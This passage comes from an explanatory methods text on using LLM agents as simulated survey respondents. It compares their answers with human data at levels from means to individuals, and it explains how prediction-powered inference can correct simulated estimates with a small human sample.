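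Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. With only 16 models in the comparison, a correlation can be off by about 0.5 in either direction, and the study used one task per trait. The models also gave their own answers, without personas, so the study does not test whether an agent with a sexist persona would write a sexist letter.

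A study of the ultimatum game comes closer to that case. One player offers a split of some money, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave 17 open models personas at five levels of selfishness. The share of fair offers fell from 91 per cent at the lowest level to 17 per cent at the highest. The agents accepted unfair offers about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their persona, although how much they mentioned fairness in their written reasons did vary with the persona.

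Infected Smallville has a similar gap. Conversations fell by 48 per cent after the swine flu article while the group-affiliation score barely moved, so the score would not have predicted the drop. In *Stable Personas*, the agents' self-reports also held steady over a long conversation while their conduct, as rated by observers, drifted.

In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of whether agents act on their own answers. They first surveyed each agent alone about its view of a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and about its openness to persuasion. Then they paired the agents for a conversation, and another model rated from 1 to 5 how much the two agreed by the end. They drew their predictions from theories of discussion and persuasion, and tested nine open models.

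| Prediction from the survey answers | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| The further apart the views, the less agreement | 5 of 9 |
| The more open the pair, the more agreement | 7 of 9 |
| A firm stance makes opposed pairs agree less | 1 of 9 |
| A shared dislike unites as well as a shared liking | 0 of 9 |
| With identical views, the topic makes no difference | 0 of 9 |
| Opposed pairs with closed minds agree least | 1 of 9 |

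With Google's Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs of agents with identical views to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends, as one would expect. But agreement averaged only 2.6 when both agents strongly disliked something, compared with 4.8 when both strongly liked it. Among pairs with opposite views, the least open agents agreed the most.

The bottom four rows exaggerate the failure somewhat. Some tests required a statistically significant difference in every comparison, so a model could fail because of noise. The model that rated the conversations may have mistaken shared hostility to a topic for disagreement between the speakers. The study included no human pairs, who might have failed some of the tests too, and its largest model had only 12 billion parameters. Even so, most models got the broad trends right and almost none got the finer ones right, and a researcher who checked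 only the broad trends would have missed the failure on the finer ones.

### People's answers are imperfect guides too

Human self-reports also predict behaviour poorly. Liu gives one of many examples, a questionnaire on avoiding emotions whose scores related only modestly to observed avoidance. A weak link between an agent's answers and its conduct therefore doesn't disqualify simulated respondents by itself, since agents shouldn't be held to a standard that people do not meet. The FSMI evidence described at the start mostly relates scores to personality, age and life circumstances, so there is little evidence of how well the scale predicts conduct even in people.

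The agents' errors differ in kind from people's, however. In the human study of 4,166 participants that Ferraz and colleagues used as their benchmark, each extra point on a selfishness questionnaire roughly halved the odds of a fair offer. The score also predicted how people responded to unfair offers, though Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of that effect. People's answers modestly predict their behavior in both roles, whereas the agents' personas affected their offers too strongly and had no effect on their responses to offers. A researcher can allow for a modest link of known size, but not for one that is too strong in one situation and absent in another.

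A town simulation can measure the link directly if the team gives the scale on the evening of 13 February, just after the agents have read the article, and correlates each agent's group-affiliation score with the number of conversations it has the next day. If the team waited until the end of that day to give the scale, the correlation would partly reflect the log. The team should calculate the correlation separately within each branch, because the article changes both numbers.

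One run would give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the true value were 0.3, the 95 per cent interval from 25 agents would run from about −0.1 to 0.6. Averaging over ten runs would narrow it to roughly 0.2 to 0.4, but that interval would apply only to these 25 personas, because every run reuses them. If the correlation stayed near zero over ten runs, the affiliation score would reflect the paragraph that introduced each character and very little of how that character behaves in the town.

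## Comparing the answers with human data

Agents' answers can pass every check on a scale's internal structure and still be two points higher than people's. A researcher needs people's answers to the same items to find such an error. The researcher also has to decide which features of the two sets should match, because simulated answers can be accurate in one respect and badly wrong in another.

### Six levels of agreement

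| Level | What the researcher compares | A claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The average answers of agents and people | Americans score about 4 on disease avoidance |
| Spread | The standard deviations | People disagree a good deal about immigration |
| Associations | The correlations between answers to different questions | People who fear infection also want more time alone |
| Subgroup differences | The gaps between groups of respondents | Women score higher than men on neuroticism |
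| Treatment effects | The gaps between those who met a scenario and those who did not | News of an outbreak raises disease avoidance |
| Individuals | Each agent's answer and that of the person it copies | This customer would refuse the offer |

Suppose half the people in a survey answer 2 on a seven-point item and the other half answer 6. If every agent answers 4, the mean is correct, but their answers have no spread and cannot correlate with anything. If each agent instead answers one point higher than the person it copies, the mean is one point too high, but the spread, correlations and gaps between groups are correct.

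Errors in points are easy to read, but a comparison across several scales needs a common unit:

standardised error = (agents' mean − people's mean) ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

The human standard deviation belongs in the denominator because the agents' own may be so small that any error would look enormous.

Answers from two samples of people also differ somewhat, so the agents' error should be compared with the difference between human samples. A researcher can measure that difference by splitting the human sample at random and comparing the halves. If the agents' answers are as close to one half's answers as the other half's are, the agents are as accurate as that sample can show.

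### The Smallville scores beside human ones

The answers from Pick and colleagues are a natural comparison for Infected Smallville because the team collected them in two waves, one before the Covid-19 pandemic (mid-2016 to late 2019) and one during its first year (April to November 2020). The table compares the American means with the agents' means, using the average of 6.22 for the three swine flu runs.

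| Subscale | Americans, 2016–19 | Americans, 2020 | Change | Agents, no article | Agents, swine flu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease avoidance | 4.05 | 5.13 | +1.08 | 3.48 | 6.22 | +2.74 |
| Affiliation: group | 4.63 | 4.43 | −0.20 | 6.29 | 6.10 | −0.19 |
| Affiliation: independence | 4.88 | 5.17 | +0.29 | 3.11 | 3.39 | +0.28 |
| Affiliation: exclusion concern | 4.11 | 3.63 | −0.48 | 4.04 | 4.06 | +0.02 |

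The agents' means are far from the human means on two of the four subscales. Before receiving any news, the agents scored 1.5 human standard deviations above Americans on group affiliation and 1.6 below them on independence. Americans rated time alone slightly above belonging to a group, whereas the agents rated belonging to a group more than three points above time alone. The agents' mean for group affiliation was 6.29, and the highest national mean in either wave was 5.65, for Italy in 2020. Only one of the 61 national samples, Senegal's in the first wave, had a lower mean for independence than the agents.

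Part of this gap may be real, since 25 neighbours who share a café and know one another might well be more sociable than the average American. But one would also expect a gap this size from a model that leans towards agreeable answers, and the agents' scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The agents started fairly close to Americans on disease avoidance, 0.4 standard deviations below them, and then rose two and a half times as far. Disease avoidance rose in 17 of the 19 countries that took part in both waves, and the average change across all 19 was a rise of 0.63 points. The mean rose most in Brazil, by 1.52 points, and hardly changed in China, Thailand, Russia and Spain. After one newspaper article and one day, the agents scored almost a point above the highest national mean in the pandemic wave (5.34, in Nigeria). The hints in the planning prompt may explain some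 of the excess.

The changes in group affiliation and independence match the American ones to within a hundredth of a point. That looks like a striking success, but it is weak evidence. If each American sample had about 200 people, the number that Pick and colleagues aimed for in each country, the 95 per cent interval for the change in group affiliation runs from about −0.43 to 0.03. The agents could have shown no change at all, or twice as much, and still have fitted the human data. The match also depends on the choice of country:

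| Change between the waves | Group | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| United Kingdom | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| Canada | +0.16 | +0.83 |
| New Zealand | +0.35 | −0.16 |

Group affiliation rose in 11 of the 19 countries and fell in eight. A researcher who had compared the same agents' answers with those of Canadians or New Zealanders would have reported that they failed to match. On exclusion concern, the agents did not reproduce a half-point fall among Americans.

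The human changes may also have causes other than a disease threat. Pick and colleagues took convenience samples of students, community members and paid online workers, and questioned different people in each wave. Across all countries, the average age rose from 24 to 29 between the waves, so some of the change between 2019 and 2020 may come from differences in who answered. The 2020 respondents had also lived through weeks or months of a pandemic, with its closures, lost work and illness, while the agents had read a few sentences about swine flu. Each human mean is based on six items, and the agents may not have answered all of them.

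### Human experiments with the same article

The ideal comparison would be an experiment in which people read the swine flu article, or no article, and then filled in the FSMI. The article does come from human research. Choi and colleagues adapted it from *Immunizing against Prejudice* (Ackerman, Huang and colleagues, 2011), which tested whether protection against disease reduces prejudice towards outsiders. In the first study, vaccinated people who had been reminded of the threat of disease showed less prejudice against immigrants than unvaccinated people did. In the second, describing vaccination in terms of immunity removed the link between people's general aversion to germs and their prejudice. A press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *A Vaccination Against Social Prejudice*, gives the sizes of these two studies as 135 and 26 participants. In a third study, washing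 their hands changed how people perceived members of other groups.

None of this gives a human figure to compare with 2.74 points, because the studies measured prejudice and the FSMI did not appear until five years later. No direct replication of the three studies seems to exist, and a replication of a related finding gives reason for caution. In 2011, two other psychologists reported that people who had recently been ill paid more attention to disfigured faces, as if to protect a weakened body. *Preregistered Direct Replication of "Sick Body, Vigilant Mind"* (Tybur, Jones and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 402 people and, according to the replication database FORRT, found no such effect. Joshua Ackerman co-wrote the 2011 prejudice paper, this replication and Infected Smallville, so the Smallville team evidently knew that parts of the human evidence are uncertain.

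A simulation cannot resolve that uncertainty, because a model whose training data included the theory of the behavioural immune system may behave as the theory predicts whether or not people do.

### Spread and associations

Most published comparisons begin with means, on which simulations often appear fairly accurate. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* compared GPT-5.4 with 2,012 people in Singapore who took part in the World Values Survey. For each simulated respondent, the model received 14 demographic facts about a real participant, then answered eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or theft can be justified. The researchers generated every respondent 30 times with each of two methods, which they called slow (a separate call for each block of questions) and fast (all the questions in one call). The means were off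 by an average of 0.40 human standard deviations with the slow method and 0.37 with the fast one.

The spread of the answers matched far less closely. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on all 27 questions, and on average kept 24 per cent (slow) and 23 per cent (fast) of the human standard deviation. On eight questions the standard deviation was zero with both methods. Every simulated Singaporean said that claiming benefits they were not entitled to is never justifiable, a 1 on a ten-point scale, while the real ones averaged 2.51 with a standard deviation of 2.20. The model came closest on homosexuality, where it kept about two-thirds of the human spread. The researchers suggest that the model recognised that Singaporeans openly disagree on this subject.

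A researcher who used these answers to describe public opinion would have got the average view roughly right but missed nearly all the disagreement.

The agents' answers also reproduced the associations between questions poorly. The researchers measured the association between each pair of questions with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and then checked whether the same pairs had strong or weak associations in the agents' and the humans' answers. On immigration, the two patterns correlated at 0.28 with the slow method and 0.42 with the fast one. On ethics, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.69. A random resample of the human respondents, used to estimate how much mismatch chance alone could cause, gave correlations of at least 0.998 on both subjects.

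Models' answers often vary less than people's, but not always, and much depends on what the persona contains. The Singapore personas contained only demographic facts. When Suchecki and Florès added 21 personal values to theirs, the models' answers to some questions varied more than people's. Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, found too little variation on one scale of a questionnaire and too much on another. They had GPT-4o describe 826 students at Spanish universities, with the same ages and genders as a real sample, and then answer 24 yes-or-no personality items as each of them. Each of the four scales runs from 0 to 6. On the scale that detects attempts to make a good impression, the standard deviation was 0.60 for the simulated students and 1.61 for the real ones. On extraversion it was 2.67 for the simulated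 students and 1.83 for the real ones.

That second figure is almost as large as the scale allows. With a mean of 2.21, the simulated students' standard deviation could not have exceeded 2.89, the value if every student scored either 0 or 6. So the model must have played most of the students as complete introverts or complete extraverts, whereas most people fall in between.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) suggests that not all of the lost spread is specific to language models. Ku, Liu and colleagues predicted Taiwanese voters' political attitudes from their other answers in the same survey. Three open models kept between 67 and 85 per cent of the human standard deviation. A random forest, an ordinary statistical model, kept 72 per cent after training on about 960 of the voters. Any method that makes a best guess for each person will lose spread. If a person's other answers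 leave it unclear whether the next one will be a 2 or a 6, the best single guess may be a 4, although nobody like that person would say 4. A realistic sample therefore needs draws from the range of likely answers instead of best guesses.

Each of Ku and colleagues' prompts also included figures for how the whole population had answered the question, which the Singapore model was not given. This probably explains part of the difference between 24 and 85 per cent, but researchers can only supply such figures after surveying people.

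### Subgroup differences

The Spanish study also shows that a simulation can get the direction of a difference between two groups right while getting both groups' means wrong. The simulated students scored 2.21 on extraversion and 3.28 on neuroticism, while the real students scored 4.56 and 2.52. Yet simulated women scored 0.85 points higher on neuroticism than simulated men, and real women scored 0.58 points higher than real men. Ferreira and colleagues gave the questionnaire in six languages, and the gap was statistically significant and in the same direction in all of them.

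The model had learned a well-known average difference between women and men and exaggerated it somewhat. It did less well with a less familiar one. On the impression scale, the real men and women were 0.69 points apart, a significant gap, but the simulated ones were only 0.09 apart. A researcher who checks a simulation only on familiar group differences will overestimate how well it captures unfamiliar ones, which are usually the reason for doing the study.

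### Treatment effects

Simulations have had their best results with treatment effects, and an agent that is always too friendly can still react to news by the right amount. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative set of Americans who had seen each version of the material, and calculated effects from its answers. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, as well as or better than human forecasters' predictions did. The journal version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's training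 data ended before many of the studies were published, so the model cannot have memorized all the results.

This is strong evidence that researchers can use simulated answers to predict which of several interventions will work best. It is weaker evidence about how large an effect will be, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If four real effects are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points and the simulated ones are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the correlation is 1 even though every estimate is three times too large. The Smallville agents may similarly have reacted to the epidemic in the right direction but too strongly.

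Other tests have found similar errors in the size of effects. *The AI interviewer* summarises one in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects, though with distorted sizes, and only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. In Smallville, conversations dropped more sharply between strangers than between acquaintances. That difference is an interaction, so these results suggest that researchers should trust it less than the overall drop.

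A researcher who only wants to know the size of an effect may not need agents. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models directly to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. Any study that draws conclusions from thousands of simulated answers should therefore report how well the same model predicts the result when asked for it directly.

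Agents most easily reproduce the results of famous experiments. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option they already have. Their agents showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment but did not show it in an unpublished one, probably because the training data contained the classic result. The agents also failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding a third product to a pair changes which of the original two people prefer.

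The way a benchmark scores treatment effects can hide exaggeration as well. Li and colleagues tested 12 models against 15 published studies of online security and privacy. For the behavioural experiments they divided the rate of a behaviour in one condition by the rate in the other, and converted the ratio r, when it was above 1, to a score out of 100:

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) ÷ ln(100)

This formula does not use the human ratio. If people disclose 1.4 times as much on a casual website as on a formal one, agents that reproduce this exactly score 54, while agents that disclose 63 times as much score 95. The scores above 95 that Li and colleagues report for some behavioural tests therefore indicate very large simulated effects, which few human experiments could match. A score of 50 means that the treatment had no effect, and the median behavioural test scored only 51.5.

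Their results also show that doing better at one level can mean doing worse at another. Of four kinds of persona, those written around the specific situation in each experiment gave the best scores for behaviour and the worst for attitudes (54, against 72 for the best kind). When the researchers asked agents whether they shred personal documents, 754 of 759 agents with these personas chose the top answer. With personas that described only a general outlook on privacy, 461 did, and many of the others explained that they had no shredder. None of the 12 models scored best on all three of attitudes, behaviour and the relations between measures, and newer or larger models did not reliably do better.

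### Individuals: a test of 164 outcomes

Copying particular people is the hardest level and has the largest commercial promise. Peng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of it so far. They used a public data set of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, taking nearly two and a half hours on average. The questions covered demographics, 19 personality tests, reasoning ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on bias, and prices. To create a digital twin of each person, the researchers put all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

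Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes in total. The topics included hiring by algorithm, sharing news, luxury goods, fairness and creativity, and some of the materials had never been published. 1,784 people took part, and each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart. The researchers preregistered the studies, the outcomes and the use of correlation as the main measure, but added the other comparisons below after seeing the data.

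They measured accuracy for each outcome as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between a person's answer and the twin's) ÷ (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, which gives an accuracy of 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who score higher than others also have twins that score higher. The table compares the twins with three simpler alternatives, and its third column expresses accuracy as the typical error on a seven-point scale.

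| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Miss on a seven-point scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 1.5 points | 0.20 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 points | 0.15 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 1.6 points | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 2.2 points | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent is 12 percentage points above that of random answers, which reach 63 per cent because a guess on a short scale is seldom far off. Nearly all of that improvement came from what the model had learned about how people answer in general. Adding two and a half hours of personal data raised the accuracy by 1.4 points, and the difference between the twins and the demographic personas was too small to distinguish from chance.

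The personal data helped the twins rank people. The correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.20 and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But 0.20 is low, and the twins' answers can account for about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the differences between people.

Peng and colleagues also compared group averages. The twins' mean differed from the human mean by 0.352 human standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. By their estimate, more than a thousand twins predicted a population's average answer about as accurately as ten randomly chosen people would. The average of n randomly chosen people has an error variance of σ² ÷ n, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and the twins' squared error is about 0.352² × σ² = 0.12σ². The two are equal when n is about eight, which Peng and colleagues round to ten. The true number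 is probably below eight, because squaring an average error understates the average of the squared errors.

### How the twins went wrong

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues measured the distance between sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (0.175) than to those of the people they copied (0.252), and closest to those of the personas with only demographic facts (0.132). The model evidently used the demographic facts to predict how such a person would answer, and made little use of the person's several hundred specific answers.

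The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious habits. They were also consistently more favourable towards people and technology than the people they represented. They more often said that people are fair and trustworthy, and they minded hiring algorithms and targeted advertising less. A model with these leanings would also give high group-affiliation scores, like those in Smallville. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, and they reasoned better about numbers than their human counterparts.

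Peng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, models from DeepSeek and Google, other temperatures, and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the original data. The highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 without the extra training, at temperature zero. Summaries one-tenth as long as each person's full record worked about as well as the full records.

They also asked 68 experts, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for people and for twins. The true treatment effect fell within the 95 per cent interval of the experts' predictions in all five cases for people, but in only two for twins. The experts were evidently worse at predicting how simulated people would react, so an expert's impression that simulated results look plausible is a poor substitute for human data.

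### Why interview-based agents seem more accurate

These results seem to contradict a well-known success, in which Joon Sung Park, who led the original Smallville study, and a larger team built agents of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. They reported 85 per cent accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Peng and colleagues point out that the two studies report different quantities.

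The 85 per cent is a relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ accuracy with which people repeat their own answers later

Dividing an agent's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers is fair, because people contradict themselves and no agent can predict a person better than that person's own second attempt. But it raises every score, including those of poor methods. In an earlier test of the twins in the public data set, an accuracy of 72 per cent became a relative accuracy of 88 per cent, so people must have repeated their own answers with an accuracy of about 82 per cent. If that held for the 19 new studies, the new twins' accuracy of 74.8 per cent would become a relative accuracy of 91 per cent, and random answers would score 77 per cent. A relative accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the relative accuracy of random answers for comparison.

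The correlations differ even more. Park's team calculated a correlation across questions for each person, and Peng and colleagues calculated one across people for each question. Here is an invented example with three people, three statements and a seven-point scale:

| Respondent | Family matters to me | Cheating on taxes is fine | I enjoy parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 3 |
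| Cal | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| The agent, for all three | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The agent gives everyone the same answers. Its correlation with each person across the questions is still high (1 for Ana, 0.96 for Ben and 0.99 for Cal) because almost everybody values family and disapproves of cheating. Its correlation across people is undefined because its answers don't vary from person to person. A high correlation across questions mostly shows that an agent knows which statements are popular. A psychologist who wants to know who avoids infection more than others, or a company that wants to know who will buy, needs the correlation across people.

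The studies also differed in their questions. A model may have learned much about the well-known General Social Survey in training, whereas many of the 19 new studies used unpublished material. An interview may also provide better information than a questionnaire, but nobody outside Park's team can check this because the team has not made the interviews public.

### How well could anyone predict these answers?

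A correlation of 0.20 could mean that the model used the personal data badly, or that the data are only weakly related to how a person will answer a new question. To separate these explanations, Peng and colleagues trained a standard prediction program on the same personal data and some people's real answers to each outcome, then tested it on the other people. Even after learning from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. So most of the difficulty is that people's answers to a new question depend only loosely on their 500 earlier ones. By correlation, the twins did as well as the program did after learning from about 180 people, even though the twins had seen no answers to the new questions. By accuracy, they matched the program after it had learned from about 75.

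The Taiwanese study by Ku and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave models a voter's answers to 28 questions and had them predict the answers to 14 others. The best model chose the exact answer 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3 per cent for the random forest, which had learned from other voters. Answers closely tied to party loyalty were the easiest to predict. On the question of which party would do most for welfare, the models averaged 67 per cent and the random forest 66.

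On Taiwan's central political question, whether the island should move towards independence or unification with China, the models scored 23 per cent on average and the random forest scored 56. The random forest used the same facts about each voter as the models, so those facts did contain much of the answer. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive subject. Comparing averages could have missed this failure, because two of the three models spread their answers slightly more widely than the voters did.

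## Combining simulated answers with a small human sample

Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of a whole group of digital twins is only about as accurate as the average answer of ten people, so the simulation is of limited use on its own. But a researcher who can recruit a few hundred human participants can use their answers to measure and correct the simulation's error, which may give a more precise result than the participants' answers alone.

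Suppose a team wants the average disease-avoidance score of American adults. It surveys 200 people chosen at random, who average 4.60. A model then answers the same items as 10,000 simulated adults, who average 6.00 (both figures are invented). Pooling the two sets gives

(200 × 4.60 + 10,000 × 6.00) ÷ 10,200 = 5.97

which is almost exactly the simulation's answer, error included. With 10,200 answers, the usual 95 per cent interval extends less than 0.02 points either side, so the result looks very precise and is more than a point too high. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give a yes-or-no example in which 40 per cent of people would say yes but the simulated share is 60 per cent. From about the eighteenth simulated answer, the interval no longer contains the true 40 per cent.

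Even a simulation that is usually right can mislead if its errors are related to what is being studied. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which predicted labels were 90 per cent accurate, but the 95 per cent intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

### The corrected estimate

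To correct the error, the team also has to simulate the 200 participants, each from the background facts that he or she supplied. It then calculates

estimate = human mean − λ × (simulated mean of the participants − simulated mean of the others)

where λ (lambda) is the weight on the simulated data. Say that the participants' simulated counterparts average 5.90 and that λ is 0.39. The estimate is 4.60 − 0.39 × (5.90 − 6.00) = 4.64.

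The simulated counterparts scored a little lower than the other simulated adults, which suggests that the 200 participants are slightly less worried about infection than the population, so the formula raises the human mean slightly. Adding two points to every simulated answer would leave the difference in brackets unchanged, so the simulation's overall level doesn't affect the estimate. If the participants and the others come from the same population, that difference averages zero over many samples, so the estimate is right on average however biased the model is.

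Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, applied it to simulated respondents, treating people's answers as the gold standard and the model's answers as observations that may or may not be informative.

The weight affects only the precision. With n participants, N other simulated people, standard deviations σₕ for the human answers and σₛ for the simulated ones, and a correlation r between participants' answers and those of their counterparts, the variance of the estimate is

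σₕ²/n − 2λrσₕσₛ/n + λ²σₛ²(1/n + 1/N)

Here σₕ²/n is the variance of the human mean alone, the term with r is the saving, and the last term is the noise that the simulated answers bring in. The variance is smallest when

λ = r × (σₕ ÷ σₛ) × N ÷ (N + n)

and substituting this value gives

smallest variance = (σₕ² ÷ n) × (1 − r²N ÷ (N + n))

The example used r = 0.20, σₕ = 1.4 and σₛ = 0.7, so λ = 0.2 × 2 × 0.98 = 0.39.

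### How many people the simulation adds

Dividing n by the last bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of people who would provide the same precision without any simulation. For 200 participants it is:

| Correlation r | 200 other simulated people | 2,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 204 | 208 | 208 |
| 0.30 | 209 | 218 | 220 |
| 0.50 | 229 | 259 | 267 |
| 0.70 | 265 | 361 | 392 |
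| 0.90 | 336 | 759 | 1,053 |

Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 for digital twins. At that level, an unlimited number of simulated answers adds the equivalent of about eight people to a sample of 200 and narrows the interval by 2 per cent. At 0.70, it nearly doubles the sample. The gain rises steeply because the formula squares the correlation. Using the same personal data better would not help much either. The prediction program that Peng and colleagues trained for comparison stayed below 0.29, which would turn 200 participants into at most 218.

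Whether a gain of eight people justifies the cost of simulation depends on prices. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka's guide to their software, uses $5 for a human response and one cent for a simulated one. At those prices and r = 0.20, simulating the 200 participants and 2,000 other people costs $22 and adds the equivalent of 7.5 participants, who would have cost about $37. The team saves about $15 on a $1,000 survey. If it simulates 10,000 other people instead, it spends $102 to add the equivalent of participants who would have cost about $41.

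A simulation whose answers vary too little can still help if people who score higher have simulated counterparts who also score higher, because a larger λ stretches the differences between simulated people. The simulation adds nothing on questions where the model gives everyone the same answer, as GPT-5.4 did for simulated Singaporeans on eight questions. Averaging several calls per simulated person should raise r a little, since it reduces run-to-run variance.

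Setting λ to 1 can make the estimate less precise than the human mean alone. If human and simulated answers vary equally and N is very large, the estimate's variance is 2 − 2r times that of the human mean, so setting λ to 1 helps only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.20, the variance is 1.6 times as large, and 200 participants give only as much precision as 125 would without the simulated answers.

### Gains in practice

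Adding simulated answers has produced small gains in tests on real data. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, an increase of about 13 per cent.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared several ways of simulating answers. They used three questions that large American panels had already answered: what people had eaten in the past day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept their politics out of decisions. For each question, they used 100 respondents as the human sample and treated the rest as if only their background or past answers were known. Four small models, including GPT-4o mini, simulated the answers. The table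 shows averages over the three questions.

| Source of simulated answers | Error, simulation alone | Error after correction, best λ | Change in effective sample, best λ | Change in effective sample, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56% | 4.3% | +4.0% | −32% |
| Personas written from past answers | 51% | 5.4% | +6.9% | −36% |
| Model trained on earlier waves of the survey | 35% | 2.8% | +1.7% | −37% |
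| Model trained on other surveys | 86% | 3.5% | +1.3% | −43% |

The fall in error from as much as 86 per cent to about 3 per cent is less of a success for simulation than it appears, because the corrected figures were mostly the average of 100 human answers. The best weights averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions. The largest gain in precision was 14 per cent, for personas on the food question. By the formula above, that result and the 13 per cent in the moral dilemmas correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

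Hullman and colleagues say the gains are modest partly because the models predict individual answers poorly. They add that no predictor could do very well, because the same person often answers the same question differently on two occasions. They expect better statistical methods to extract somewhat more from the same data. Training models on human answers may also help. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a project that trained two open models on about 2.9 million responses. Their prediction errors on new experiments were 26 and 30 per cent lower than GPT-4o's. The paper itself corrects simulated surveys with a weight chosen separately for each item.

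Hullman and colleagues also raise a practical problem. By the time the team has recruited enough people to estimate the simulation's error reliably, it may have enough to answer its question without the simulation. The method makes most sense where extra precision is valuable and recruiting people is expensive, as in trials of health interventions.

Correcting the overall average does not necessarily make the averages for smaller groups accurate. In the food survey, Krsteski and colleagues shifted every simulated answer by the same amount and checked seven subgroups. The error fell in six of them, but for women it rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. Researchers can instead predict the error from each person's characteristics and subtract that prediction from the person's simulated answer, but this requires enough participants of every kind. Neither approach makes the simulated answers accurate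 for individuals. The four kinds of simulation had average errors of 815 to 1,418 kilocalories in a person's daily intake, when the mean intake was 1,766.

### Where the correction goes wrong

The guarantee holds if the human participants are a random sample of the target population, the people whose answers are simulated represent that same population, everyone answers the same items after the same scenario, and nobody has adjusted the simulation to fit the participants' answers. If any of these conditions fails, the bias can return, and it will not be detectable from the interval.

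Human data from an earlier time can leave the combined estimate out of date. Pick and colleagues' American respondents averaged 4.05 on disease avoidance in 2016–19 and 5.13 in 2020. A team that had only the earlier answers and simulated everyone as of 2019 would get an estimate near 4.05. If the team instead told the 10,000 simulated others about an epidemic to bring the estimate up to date, the difference in brackets would no longer average zero, because it would include the effect of the news on the model's answers. If that effect were 2.74 points, as in Infected Smallville, a weight of 1 would give 6.79 and a weight of 0 would give 4.05. The team would have no way to choose between them, because the rule for λ minimises variance regardless of which value is closer to 5.13.

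When the participants are students or paid online workers and the target is all adults, the estimate depends on how well the model predicts the difference between the two groups. If the researchers know how the groups differ in age, education and so on, they can reweight the participants. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of the method that combines these weights with the simulation's predictions and remains valid if either the weights or the predictions are right.

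Correcting agents' answers with human answers to a different question can increase the error. The Smallville agents without an article scored 1.66 points higher than Americans in 2016–19 on group affiliation and 1.77 points lower on independence. A researcher who had human data only for group affiliation and subtracted 1.66 from the agents' independence score of 3.11 would get 1.45. The American mean was 4.88, so the correction would almost double the error.

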